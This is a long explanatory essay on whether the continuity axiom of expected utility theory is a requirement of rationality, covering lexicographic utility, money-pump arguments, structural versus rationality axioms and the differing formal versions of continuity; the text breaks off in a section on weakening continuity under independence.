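# Is the continuity axiom a requirement of rationality?

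## What does the continuity axiom say, and which preferences violate it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it knows the probability of each outcome but not which one will occur. On this account, the agent ranks its options as if it had assigned every possible outcome a number, called a utility, and compared the options' probability-weighted average utilities. Daniel Bernoulli proposed this averaging rule in 1738, partly to explain why prudent people turn down gambles that would make them richer on average. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule, which Bernoulli had assumed, from a few conditions on preference that do not mention utility.

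The continuity axiom requires, roughly, that no outcome be so good or so bad that an arbitrarily small chance of it outweighs every lesser difference. The case for it is weaker than the case for the other axioms of expected utility theory. Philosophers defend those with money pumps, which are series of offers, known in advance, that lead an agent that violates the axiom to pay for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds no full money pump for continuity, only an argument that comes close to one.

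### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theory concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to finitely many outcomes, and the probabilities add up to 1. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. An outcome describes everything the agent cares about in how things turn out, so winning £10 fairly and winning £10 by cheating are different outcomes for anyone who minds cheating.

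The mixture ApC is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Li (2025) works through an example in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a machine-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One lottery gives three outcomes the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0), and another gives them (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Mixing the lotteries with weights 0.6 and 0.4 gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The theory treats the mixture as just this list of probabilities, so it makes no difference whether one draw or two produced the result.

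A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent between them. The axioms below follow the modern form, which differs slightly from the 1944 original. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, credits the modern form to Jensen's work of 1967.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Someone comparing a job near their parents with a better-paid job abroad violates it if neither job seems better to them and the two don't seem equally good either.

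Transitivity requires that an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also find A at least as good as C. Gustafsson gives an everyday example of a violation. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when they taste no difference they prefer less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer the sweeter coffee. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

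Independence requires that if A ≻ B, then mixing A and B with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves the preference. The same holds for indifference. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should prefer "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". Both gambles give the same chance of water, so the water is no reason to reverse the ranking.

Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C be better than B and some other mixture be worse than B. Someone who prefers £20 to £10 and £10 to nothing will presumably take a 99 per cent chance of £20 over a sure £10, and a sure £10 over a 1 per cent chance of £20. Those two choices are enough to satisfy the axiom in this case.

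The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

A ≻ B exactly when Σ p_A(o)·u(o) > Σ p_B(o)·u(o),

where p_A(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery A, and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit are the same scale with different markings.

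These utilities are based on choices between lotteries, not on felt satisfaction. Fishburn illustrates the difference by asking which sum lies midway in utility between $0 and $100. For Bernoulli, it is the sum x such that the agent prefers $100 to x exactly as strongly as x to $0. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum that the agent finds exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Because their utilities are defined through lotteries, whether they exist depends partly on continuity, which is an axiom about lotteries.

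### Where the proof needs continuity

Suppose an agent prefers a car to a boat and the boat to a bicycle, three of the items Li uses for illustration. We give the car utility 1 and the bicycle utility 0. To find the boat's utility, we offer the agent a choice between the boat and a mixture that yields the car with probability p and the bicycle otherwise. The agent chooses the mixture at p = 1, where it is the car, and the boat at p = 0, where the mixture is the bicycle. The proof requires a probability in between at which the agent is exactly indifferent, and that probability becomes the boat's utility.

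Because the agent prefers the car to the bicycle, independence implies that a higher chance of the car always makes the mixture better. So if the agent prefers the mixture to the boat at p = 0.8, they also prefer it at 0.81 and at 0.9. With completeness and transitivity, this means that there is a cutoff above which the agent prefers the mixture and below which they prefer the boat.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 and the agent still prefers the mixture at exactly 0.7. The boat then ranks between that mixture and the bicycle. By continuity, there is a lottery that yields the mixture most of the time and the bicycle otherwise, and that the agent also prefers to the boat. But this is a car-or-bicycle lottery with less than a 0.7 chance of the car, and below 0.7 the agent prefers the boat, which is a contradiction. So the agent cannot prefer the mixture at 0.7. The same reasoning, with the car in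 place of the bicycle, shows that the agent cannot prefer the boat at 0.7 either. The agent must therefore be indifferent, so u(boat) = 0.7.

If a lottery gives an even chance of the boat or the car, independence lets us replace the boat with the mixture that the agent finds equally good. The lottery then becomes a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 chance of the car, and 0.85 is also its expected utility. Every lottery over the three prizes reduces in this way to some chance of the car, and the agent prefers the higher chance. With more outcomes, we do the same using the best and the worst. If there is no best or worst outcome, Fishburn builds the scale on one interval of the preference ordering and extends it to wider intervals, after checking that the wider scales agree wherever they overlap.

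Without continuity, there may be no number that represents the boat's utility. Suppose we replace the bicycle with a fatal accident, and the agent will not give up the boat for any mixture that carries a risk of the accident. The agent then prefers the boat to the mixture at every p below 1, but prefers the mixture at p = 1, where it is simply the car, so there is no probability at which the agent is indifferent. Giving the boat a utility of 1 would wrongly imply that the agent values it as much as the car, and any number below 1 would wrongly imply that the agent accepts some risk of death for the sake of the car.

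### The two kinds of violation

Formally, the axiom is that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that ApC ≻ B and B ≻ AqC. If p = 1 and q = 0 were allowed, the condition would hold trivially. Many writers call the axiom Archimedean, after the property of the real numbers that no positive number is infinitely larger than another.

Gustafsson sorts the possible violations into four forms and shows that the other axioms already exclude two of them. Suppose the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. By independence, a slightly higher chance of A makes the mixture better than B and a slightly lower chance makes it worse, so continuity holds after all. Or suppose the agent cannot rank B against some mixture. Then it has violated completeness. What remains is

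A ≻ B ≻ C, and ApC ≻ B for every p strictly between 0 and 1,

where any chance of A, however small, is worth giving up B for; and

A ≻ B ≻ C, and B ≻ ApC for every p strictly between 0 and 1,

where any risk of C, however small, makes the mixture worse than B.

The best-known example of an intolerable risk comes from the economist Armen Alchian (1953). In Gustafsson's retelling, you prefer two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but you won't accept any risk of sudden death for a chance at two candy bars instead of one. If A is two candy bars, B is one and C is death, you prefer B to ApC at every p below 1. The example is effective because refusing to risk your life for a candy bar sounds like ordinary good sense.

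The continuity axiom allows an agent to loathe death to any finite degree. Suppose two candy bars have utility 2, one candy bar has utility 1, and death has utility minus one billion. The agent is then indifferent between one bar for certain and a gamble between two bars and death when the risk of death is 1 in 1,000,000,002. It refuses the gamble at any larger risk and accepts it at any smaller one. Making death a thousand times worse shrinks the acceptable risk about a thousandfold but does not eliminate it. Alchian's chooser accepts no risk of death for the second bar, however small. Both agents would refuse a one-in-a-million risk, so the disagreement over the axiom concerns only far smaller risks.

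A preference can violate continuity even when none of the outcomes is catastrophic. Fishburn gives a version of the candy case with $2, $1 and execution, and then a milder one. You can have $10,000,000 for certain, or a gamble that pays $10,000,020 if a fair coin comes up heads at least once before the nth toss and nothing otherwise. At n = 31 the chance of getting nothing is 1 in 2³⁰, or roughly one in a billion, and it halves with every further toss. Someone who takes the certain $10,000,000 no matter how large n is violates continuity, although the worst possible outcome is winning nothing. Fishburn also noted in 1988 that, although the examples were plausible, there was almost no experimental evidence of people having such preferences.

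The opposite kind of violation, where any chance of something good is enough, also has natural examples. Suppose a dying patient wants above all to live and cares about money only after that. Let A be a cure that costs everything the patient owns, B death with a million dollars left to the family, and C death with nothing left. If the patient would give up the legacy for any chance of the cure, then ApC ≻ B for every p above 0. Alchian's chooser also puts life strictly ahead of everything else. The only difference is that the middle option in Alchian's case already includes survival.

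### Hausner's theorem

Preferences like these fall only slightly outside expected utility theory. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, one can still describe the agent as maximising expected utility, but the utility of an outcome is now a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares two lotteries by the expectation of the first number. If these expectations are exactly equal, it compares the expectations of the second, and so on down the list. This is called lexicographic expected utility because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter, then by the second where the first letters match.

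*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem for lists of utilities of finite length d. Continuity holds if the agent needs only one utility (d = 1), which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's case, and fails if the agent needs more. A finite list is always enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but infinitely many outcomes may require an infinite list. According to Fishburn, denying continuity leaves the idea of expected utility intact, while denying the other axioms damages it.

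Without continuity, we have to assume slightly more about independence. Independence, as stated above, covers indifference as well as preference. Fishburn uses continuity to derive the part about indifference from the other axioms. That derivation fails without it, so Hausner's theorem has to assume both parts.

Preferences also determine the lists less precisely than they determine ordinary utilities. Changing the zero or unit of any utility in a list, or adding any multiple of a higher-priority utility to a lower-priority one, does not change the preferences the list represents. If survival comes first and money second, adding a million to the money score of every outcome in which the agent survives changes none of its preferences, because money matters only between lotteries with the same chance of survival, and those lotteries receive the same expected bonus. So there is no fact about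 how many dollars a life is worth to such an agent, which fits its refusal to accept a lower chance of survival for any sum of money.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* traces the levels of priority to the intervals between better and worse lotteries. All but one of Hausner's axioms sort these intervals into equivalence classes, which account for the hierarchy. In the candy case, the step from one bar to two belongs to a lower class than the step from death to one bar. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) drops completeness as well as continuity and still obtains a representation built from lexicographically ordered utilities. Independence seems to give the theory its structure, while continuity reduces the list of utilities to one number.

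### A worked example: survival and money

Suppose an agent cares first about surviving and second about money. Each outcome has two utilities. The first is 1 if the agent survives and 0 if the agent dies, and the second is the number of dollars the agent has or leaves behind. Let A be surviving with $10,000, or (1, 10,000). Let B be surviving with $1,000, or (1, 1,000), and let C be dying and leaving nothing, or (0, 0).

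We evaluate a lottery by taking the expectation of each part separately. Blume et al. describe this procedure in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, where each gamble receives a vector of expected utilities and the lexicographic order ranks the vectors. The mixture ApC has the value (p, 10,000p). Here is how it compares with B as the risk of death falls.

| Option | Expected survival | Expected money |
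|---|---|---|
| B, $1,000 and no risk | 1 | $1,000 |
| ApC with a 10% risk of death | 0.9 | $9,000 |
| ApC with a 0.1% risk | 0.999 | $9,990 |
| ApC with a one-in-a-million risk | 0.999999 | $9,999.99 |

B is better on the survival column in every comparison, so the agent never considers the money. The same is true at any p below 1, so no mixture of A and C is preferred to B, and continuity fails.

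The other three axioms hold. Preferences are complete because the rule ranks any two options by survival if they differ in survival, by money if they differ only in money, and as equal if they differ in neither. To see that preferences are transitive, suppose X is preferred to Y and Y to Z. Then survival is at least as high in X as in Y, and at least as high in Y as in Z. If it is strictly higher in either comparison, X beats Z on survival. If all three have the same survival, X has more money than Y and Y has more than Z, so X beats Z on money.

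The agent's preferences satisfy independence. Suppose job X offers expectations of (0.99, 50,000) and job Y offers (0.98, 80,000). The agent prefers X because it is safer. Mixing each job, half and half, with a third job Z at (0.90, 20,000) gives (0.945, 35,000) and (0.94, 50,000), and the mixture containing X is still safer. The same holds for any jobs. If X and Y are each given weight p in a mixture with the same Z, the difference between the mixtures is p times the difference between X and Y, in both survival and money. Since p is positive, each difference keeps its sign and a difference of zero stays zero, so the agent ranks the mixtures as it ranks X and Y.

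The dying patient's preferences fit the same pair of utilities. The cure that costs everything is (1, 0), death with a legacy is (0, 1,000,000), and death with nothing is (0, 0). A gamble that gives the cure with probability p and death with nothing otherwise has expected utility (p, 0), which ranks above (0, 1,000,000) for any p above 0. The same agent can therefore violate continuity in both ways, depending on which three options it faces.

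The agent's preferences can still satisfy continuity over some lotteries. Shakerinava and colleagues study a general form of the example under the name Safety First, in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They still assume continuity for lotteries among the safe outcomes. Similarly, when this agent is certain to survive, it ranks lotteries by expected money, so expected utility theory describes those preferences exactly.

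A violation can also be hard to see. Compare a 50 per cent chance of surviving with $1,000, written (0.5, 500), with a chance p of surviving penniless, written (p, 0), where death leaves nothing in either case. The agent prefers the penniless option when p is above 0.5 and the other when p is below it, so these lotteries satisfy the axiom as stated. But when p is exactly 0.5, the two offer the same chance of survival, and the agent prefers the first for its expected $500. There is therefore a cutoff without indifference at the cutoff, which the argument about the boat ruled out. The violation appears when we compare (0.5, 500), (0.5, 0) and certain death. The agent prefers them in that order, but adding any extra chance of death to (0.5, 500) makes it worse than (0.5, 0).

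Even a scale that does not work by averaging cannot assign each lottery a single number in the right order, as A, B and C show. For each survival probability s between 0 and 1, compare a chance s of A with a chance s of B, with death otherwise. The two lotteries tie on survival and the first is better on money, so the first must get a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different values of s cannot overlap, because a higher chance of survival is always preferred. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so each value of s would need its own fraction. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many values of s and only countably many fractions.

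## Is continuity a norm or a condition for the mathematics to work?

An agent that puts survival strictly before money satisfies every axiom except continuity, and no single utility function can represent its preferences. We could conclude that the agent is irrational, or that continuity is only an assumption that lets von Neumann and Morgenstern give each outcome one number, not a rule for choosing well. People who draw the second conclusion often call the axiom "structural" or "technical".

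Calling continuity a condition for the mathematics to work can mean at least three different things: that the axiom requires a rich supply of options, that a theorem depends on it, or that an agent who violates it makes no mistake. One of these claims can be true without the others. For instance, the theorem depends on transitivity, which most decision theorists consider a requirement of rationality.

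### The supply of options

In *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (1956), the philosopher Patrick Suppes distinguishes structure axioms from rationality axioms. A structure axiom is usually a claim that something exists. Suppes's example is a bread distributor who must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves the evening before delivery, without knowing whether it will rain. Ordering 700 earns him $21 whether or not it rains. Ordering 900 earns $17 if it rains and $26.50 if it doesn't.

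One of Suppes's axioms requires another decision whose result lies halfway between these two, both in rain and in dry weather. If the distributor values every dollar equally, that decision would earn $19 in rain and $23.75 otherwise. Ordering 800 loaves comes close, earning $19 and $24. Even an exact match would not be enough, because the axiom would then require a decision halfway between the new one and each of the old ones, and so on forever. Suppes concludes that the theory does not apply to the distributor's situation, and he declines to call the distributor irrational for having too few options.

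Continuity restricts how an agent may rank lotteries, not which lotteries are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already assumes that the set of lotteries contains every mixture of its members. Alchian's chooser, who won't risk death for a second candy bar, prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. All of those gambles are already available, so adding more options would not remove the violation of continuity.

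The axiom can still look like a claim about existence, because it says that "there is" a suitable probability. Suppes's own version, the Archimedean axiom, has the same form. It says that if we halve any gap between two options often enough, it becomes no larger than any other gap we choose. Take the gap between one candy bar and death. The first halving replaces death with an even chance of one bar or death, the second with a 1-in-4 risk of death, and the tenth with a 1-in-1,024 risk. To compare the remaining gap with the value of a second bar, we toss a coin. The agent gets two bars on heads, and one bar with the remaining risk of death on tails. The axiom requires that, after enough halvings, the agent like this gamble at least as much as one bar for certain, which Alchian's chooser never does.

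Suppes counts the Archimedean axiom as a rationality axiom because another of his axioms guarantees that the halfway options exist. Without that guarantee, he writes, he would have to count it as a structure axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries also include all the halfway options, so by Suppes's criterion their continuity axiom is a rationality axiom too. But Suppes never argues that someone who violates the axiom chooses badly. He says that such an axiom is necessary for measuring utility, and that the options it requires are not unreasonable to expect.

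Supply and preference are easier to confuse in the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage (1954), which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another. Savage's sixth postulate requires that, for any terrible outcome, we can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many events, each small enough that the agent would still prefer the first option if it led to the terrible outcome in that event. An agent might violate this because it recognises only two states, rain and no rain, and so has no small events to use. Or it might have a coin that it can toss as often as it likes, but still refuse even the smallest chance of death.

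Savage defends the postulate by pointing out that repeated coin tosses provide events as improbable as we want. This answers the worry that there are too few states, but it gives Alchian's chooser no reason to accept a tiny risk. Suppes and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classify the postulate as structural. That label fits Suppes's paraphrase, which mentions only the probabilities of events, but it fits the encyclopedia's statement less well, because that statement is about preferences and the encyclopedia itself compares the postulate to continuity.

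Continuity restricts preferences, but it could still be an assumption of convenience rather than a requirement of rationality. Savage also restricts preferences by assuming that the agent prefers at least one option to another, since we can't infer beliefs from the choices of someone who is indifferent to everything. Such a person would be strange, but it is hard to see what rule of rationality they break. Suppes also classifies this assumption as structural.

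### What the theorem leaves open

Every agent that maximises the expectation of a single real-valued utility satisfies continuity. If u(A) > u(B) > u(C), the agent prefers the mixture ApC to B when p is greater than

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)),

and prefers B when p is smaller. This fraction always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there are suitable probabilities on both sides of it. Anyone who is already sure that rational agents have such a utility must therefore accept the axiom. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was supposed to give us a reason to believe that rational agents have such a utility, and it uses continuity as a premise. We can't then defend the premise by appealing to the conclusion.

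The fact that an expected utility representation requires continuity doesn't show that continuity is merely technical. The representation also requires completeness, transitivity and independence, since any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies them. If an axiom lacked normative force whenever the representation depended on it, those three axioms would lack it too.

An axiom that a theorist includes for the sake of a proof can also turn out to be a requirement of rationality. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory has an axiom called Impartiality, which we can use to test whether an agent finds two propositions equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless offers an argument that any reasonable person satisfies it. Suppose you are indifferent between two propositions that can't both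 be true, and also between "the first or a holiday" and "the second or a holiday", although you would like the holiday more than either proposition. Then you must find the two propositions equally probable, because otherwise you would prefer the combination that made the holiday likelier. In that case, you should remain indifferent when we replace the holiday with anything else. Whether or not this argument succeeds, Jeffrey's reason for including the axiom doesn't refute it.

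Hausner's theorem shows that an agent that violates only continuity needs a list of utilities instead of a single utility. So the question is whether rationality requires us to be able to put everything we care about on one real-valued scale, which is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the view that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences.

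Other arguments for maximising expected utility don't settle this either. One, which Schwarz presents in the textbook chapter *Risk*, appeals to the long run. If a bet on a fair coin costs £0.40 and pays £1 on heads, someone who takes it repeatedly can be confident that their average profit will approach the expected profit of £0.10. This is a reason to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. But an official who puts lives strictly before money has the same reason to choose policies by the expected number of lives saved, and to use expected cost to break ties. The argument supports averaging a utility once we have one, but it doesn't show that the official must combine lives and money into a single utility rather than average each separately.

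### Writers who treat the axiom as optional

Some defenders of expected utility theory accept most of its axioms as requirements of rationality, but not continuity. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Fallenstein (2012) asks which axioms an agent must satisfy to have a consistent direction in which it tries to steer the future.

Fallenstein thinks that independence passes this test, because a possibility that turns out the same whatever you choose gives you no reason to choose differently. But Fallenstein knows of no comparable reasoning for continuity, and denies that it is "a necessary requirement on any coherent plan". Someone might want to save lives but refuse to accept any probability, however small, that infinitely many people suffer endless torture, and Fallenstein sees no good argument that this person lacks a coherent aim. Fallenstein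 still adopts continuity, both because it simplifies the mathematics and on the view that ordinary preferences satisfy it. The best argument in the essay is that the axiom makes almost no practical difference, since lower priorities matter only when the agent's options tie exactly on the highest one.

These are reasons for a theorist to assume the axiom, but they don't show that anyone who violates it is making a mistake. Fallenstein also doubts that people would want to keep discontinuous preferences after reflection. However, someone might abandon a coherent aim on reflection simply because it no longer seemed worth pursuing.

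Abram Demski, who writes on the same forum, reached a similar verdict by sorting the axioms of several decision theories into tiers according to how well we can justify them. Demski's *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* tests the tiers by trying to derive as many axioms as possible from the threat of bad trades. The tiers were as follows.

| Tier | Reason to accept the axiom | Example |
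|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something bad happens to agents that violate it, such as a sure loss | Transitivity |
| 2 | Violating it seems wrong, even if nothing bad follows | Independence |
| 3 | A proof needs it | Continuity |

Demski suspected that independence would eventually move up to the first tier, and wavered over whether completeness belonged in the second or the third. Demski acknowledged that many people would put continuity in the second tier, but thought it makes sense only to someone who already expects the right rule to be expected utility. Demski called the third-tier axioms structural and noted that most of them ensure a sufficiently rich set of options. Continuity doesn't, and Demski put it in the third tier because there seemed to be no independent reason to accept it. Suppes made a different complaint about his bread distributor.

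One reader replied that continuity might be structural and still harmless, because if the axiom misdescribes your preferences, assuming it anyway changes almost nothing. Like Fallenstein's main argument, this supports using the axiom in a model, but it gives little reason to criticize an agent whose preferences the model misdescribes.

In the follow-up, Demski considers games in which a bookie offers trades and then settles bets. An agent fails the test if the bookie can ensure that trading never leaves the agent better off than refusing to trade, and sometimes leaves it worse off. Demski proves that agents who pass the test maximise expected utility, but their probabilities and utilities may be nonstandard numbers, which can be infinitely large or small. Conversely, for any agent with such utilities, there is a way of valuing money and bets that lets it pass the test. An agent can therefore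 treat one outcome as infinitely worse than another without being exploitable in these games.

This supports keeping continuity out of the first tier, although the result depends on how Demski sets up the games. The money in them can also come in infinitely small amounts, because requiring ordinary money would have restricted the agent's preferences from the start. Demski also cites Stuart Armstrong's result that immunity to a generalised money pump is equivalent to satisfying all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. Neither result bears on the second tier, since an axiom could be compelling even if violating it never loses the agent money.

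### What would show that continuity is a norm

Other writers treat continuity as a requirement of rationality, like the rest of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory calls continuity and independence "compelling constraints on rational preference", though it acknowledges that both have critics. Schwarz lists continuity with the other axioms and says we would need to explain why they are all requirements of rationality to complete the argument for expected utility.

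One way to explain this would be to show that violating the axiom leads to a sure loss. Schwarz works through such an argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent has A, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can pay a penny to keep A, or it can continue. If it continues, it can take B or continue again to a final choice between A and C. The agent foresees that it would choose C at the last stage, so at the middle stage it would take B, which it prefers to C. Its first choice is therefore between B and A minus a penny, and it pays if it prefers A to B by more than a penny's worth. It could have had A for free by continuing twice and then choosing A.

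This argument is strong because it appeals only to the agent's own preferences, and because the agent loses the penny despite knowing all the offers in advance. Schwarz adds that "almost all" preferences that violate the axioms lead to similar mistakes. But "almost all" allows exceptions, and Gustafsson's failure to find a full money pump for continuity suggests that discontinuous preferences are among them.

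An axiom might also be plausible enough to accept without argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, intuitively, continuity makes an agent's evaluation of lotteries appropriately sensitive to probabilities. Yet Alchian's chooser responds to every change in the risk of death, however small, and ignores the chance of a second candy bar whenever the options differ in that risk. Calling this inappropriate assumes that a small enough increase in the risk of death is worth accepting for a candy bar, which the chooser denies. Stefánsson also notes in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that many people's intuitions favour the chooser.

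Or we might derive continuity from something more basic. The economist Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) starts from three premises about how an agent behaves in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. These imply that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. To get continuity, Hammond adds a fourth premise, that a small change in the odds cannot abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable. Alchian's chooser would reject this premise for the same reason it rejects the axiom, because one candy bar plus a chance of a second becomes unacceptable as soon as the risk of death rises above zero. Hammond's derivation therefore supports continuity less than it supports independence.

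Stefánsson starts from premises that are harder to reject. Suppose someone wants as large an income as possible, values every pound equally, and finds £40,000 a year exactly as good as an even chance of £41,000 or £39,000. We can lower the worse prize slightly and raise the chance of the better one to compensate. A two-thirds chance of £41,000 with £38,000 otherwise is just as good as £40,000, and so is a three-quarters chance of £41,000 with £37,000 otherwise. If we continue until the worse prize is nothing, the person is indifferent between £40,000 for certain and a 40/41 chance of £41,000 with nothing otherwise.

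Stefánsson assumes that the person accepts some gamble between neighbouring outcomes, that some higher chance of the better prize always makes up for a slightly worse bad prize, and that the person's indifference is transitive. These assumptions already imply that the person would risk the worst outcome for a tiny improvement. To derive the full axiom, Stefánsson adds a similar assumption about making the better prize better. The argument doesn't require the person to value every pound equally or rely on independence, which Stefánsson rejects.

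The argument depends mostly on the assumption about slightly worse prizes. Stefánsson suggests that we could see it as structural in Suppes's sense, a condition on the set of outcomes rather than on preferences. But even with every outcome and lottery available, someone could insist that, at some point as the prizes get worse, no higher chance of the better prize makes the trade worthwhile. So the assumption restricts preferences, as continuity does. Stefánsson also shows that we can consistently deny continuity if we stop making these trades before we reach catastrophic outcomes.

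In the income example, any particular stopping point is hard to justify. If a higher chance of £41,000 can compensate for a fall from £12,000 to £11,000, it's not obvious why it couldn't compensate for a fall from £11,000 to £10,000. The argument is weaker against Alchian's chooser, because no series of small losses leads from one candy bar to death. We could try to build one from increasingly severe injuries, but the chooser can reply that the last step, from the worst injury to death, is not small.

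## Do different versions of the axiom demand different things?

Stefánsson's income example ends in exact indifference between a certain income and a gamble. The continuity axiom stated in the first section instead requires one gamble that is better than the certain income and another that is worse. Decision theorists use the name "continuity" for both conditions and for at least two others. An argument for one version supports another only if the first version implies the second, and some versions have consequences that a defender of the norm may not want.

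### Four versions

Let A ≿ B mean that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The conditions are then as follows.

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strict version | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then ApC ≻ B and B ≻ AqC for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Solvability | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then ApC ~ B for some p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Mixture continuity | For all A, B and C, the sets {p : ApC ≿ B} and {p : B ≿ ApC} are closed |
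| Topological continuity | For every B, the sets {A : A ≿ B} and {A : B ≿ A} are closed |

A set is closed if it contains every limit that its members approach. For example, the set of probabilities from 0 to 0.7 is closed if it includes 0.7, but not if it leaves 0.7 out, because its members still approach 0.7.

Mixture continuity, from a 1953 paper by Israel Herstein and John Milnor, requires that if a mixture of A and C is at least as good as B at probabilities approaching p, it is also at least as good as B at p itself. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) gives a more intuitive form, which is equivalent under independence. If adding any chance of A to C, however small, makes the result better than B, then C must already be at least as good as B. The dying patient in the first section violates this. The patient prefers a gamble between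 the cure and dying with nothing to leaving a legacy, however small the chance of the cure, but prefers leaving a legacy to dying with nothing.

Topological continuity extends the requirement from mixtures of two fixed lotteries to any sequence of lotteries. If every lottery in the sequence is at least as good as B, and their probabilities approach those of another lottery, that other lottery must also be at least as good as B.

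Alchian's chooser violates all four. No gamble between two bars and death is better than one bar, and none is exactly as good. One bar is at least as good as the gamble at every p below 1 but not at p = 1, so the set of those probabilities isn't closed. As the risk of death shrinks towards zero, the gambles approach two bars for certain, which the chooser prefers to one bar even though none of the gambles is better than one bar.

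### Deriving one version from another

Mixture continuity implies the strict version if preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C, and suppose that no mixture ApC with p strictly between 0 and 1 is better than B. By completeness, B is then at least as good as every such mixture. Since p can be arbitrarily close to 1, mixture continuity implies that B is also at least as good as the mixture at p = 1, which is A. This contradicts A ≻ B, so some mixture with p strictly between 0 and 1 must be better than B. The same argument with p approaching 0 shows that some such mixture is worse than B.

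Mixture continuity also implies solvability. By completeness, every probability from 0 to 1 belongs to the set where the mixture is at least as good as B, the set where it is at most as good, or both. Mixture continuity makes both sets closed, and neither is empty. Two such sets can't cover an unbroken interval without overlapping, so at some probability the agent is indifferent between the mixture and B.

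Solvability alone doesn't imply the strict version. Someone could rank a certain win above every gamble between winning and losing, rank every such gamble above a certain loss, and find all the gambles equally good. B then lies strictly between A and C only when A is the certain win, B is a gamble and C is the certain loss. Every mixture of A and C is itself a gamble, so it is exactly as good as B. Solvability therefore holds, but the strict version fails because no mixture is better than B. This person violates independence, since raising the chance of winning from 10 to 90 per cent makes no difference to them.

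If independence holds, this can't happen. Gustafsson showed that if B is exactly as good as one mixture of A and C, a mixture with a higher chance of A is better than B and one with a lower chance is worse. The strict version therefore follows from solvability. The first section's argument about the car, the boat and the bicycle goes the other way, from the strict version to a point of indifference.

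Mixture continuity also follows. If the agent is indifferent at, say, p = 0.7, the mixture is at least as good as B from 0.7 to 1 and at most as good from 0 to 0.7. Both sets include 0.7, so both are closed. If B doesn't lie strictly between A and C, independence makes each set empty, a single endpoint or the whole interval, all of which are closed.

For an agent with complete, transitive and independent preferences over finite lotteries, the first three versions in the table are equivalent. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, topological continuity is also equivalent to them, because expected utility is then a finite sum, so small changes in the probabilities change it only slightly. With infinitely many outcomes, topological continuity can also require utility to be bounded.

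The choice of version still affects how much independence a theorist must assume. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, compares von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with Herstein and Milnor's. Herstein and Milnor assume mixture continuity, so they need only a weak form of independence, which says that if A and B are equally good, then an even chance of A or C is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses the strict version and assumes independence for all mixing proportions.

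Without any form of independence, topological continuity can be stronger than mixture continuity even with three outcomes. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, illustrate this with a function that Angelo Genocchi and Giuseppe Peano published in 1884:

f(x, y) = 2xy² / (x² + y⁴), with f(0, 0) = 0.

Along any straight line to the point (0, 0), f approaches 0. Along the curve x = y², f equals 1 everywhere except at (0, 0), where it is 0. Mixing two lotteries always moves us along a straight line, so an agent who ranked lotteries by such a function would satisfy mixture continuity but violate topological continuity. Uyanik and Khan show that the two conditions are equivalent for complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes if any mixture of two lotteries that are each at least as good as B is also at least as good as B. Independence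 implies this condition but is much stronger.

### How little indifference is enough

If we assume independence, we can weaken continuity a great deal and still derive expected utility. Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, replaces continuity with the assumption that the agent is indifferent between a few suitable lotteries. When there are three outcomes, indifference between two different lotteries is enough.

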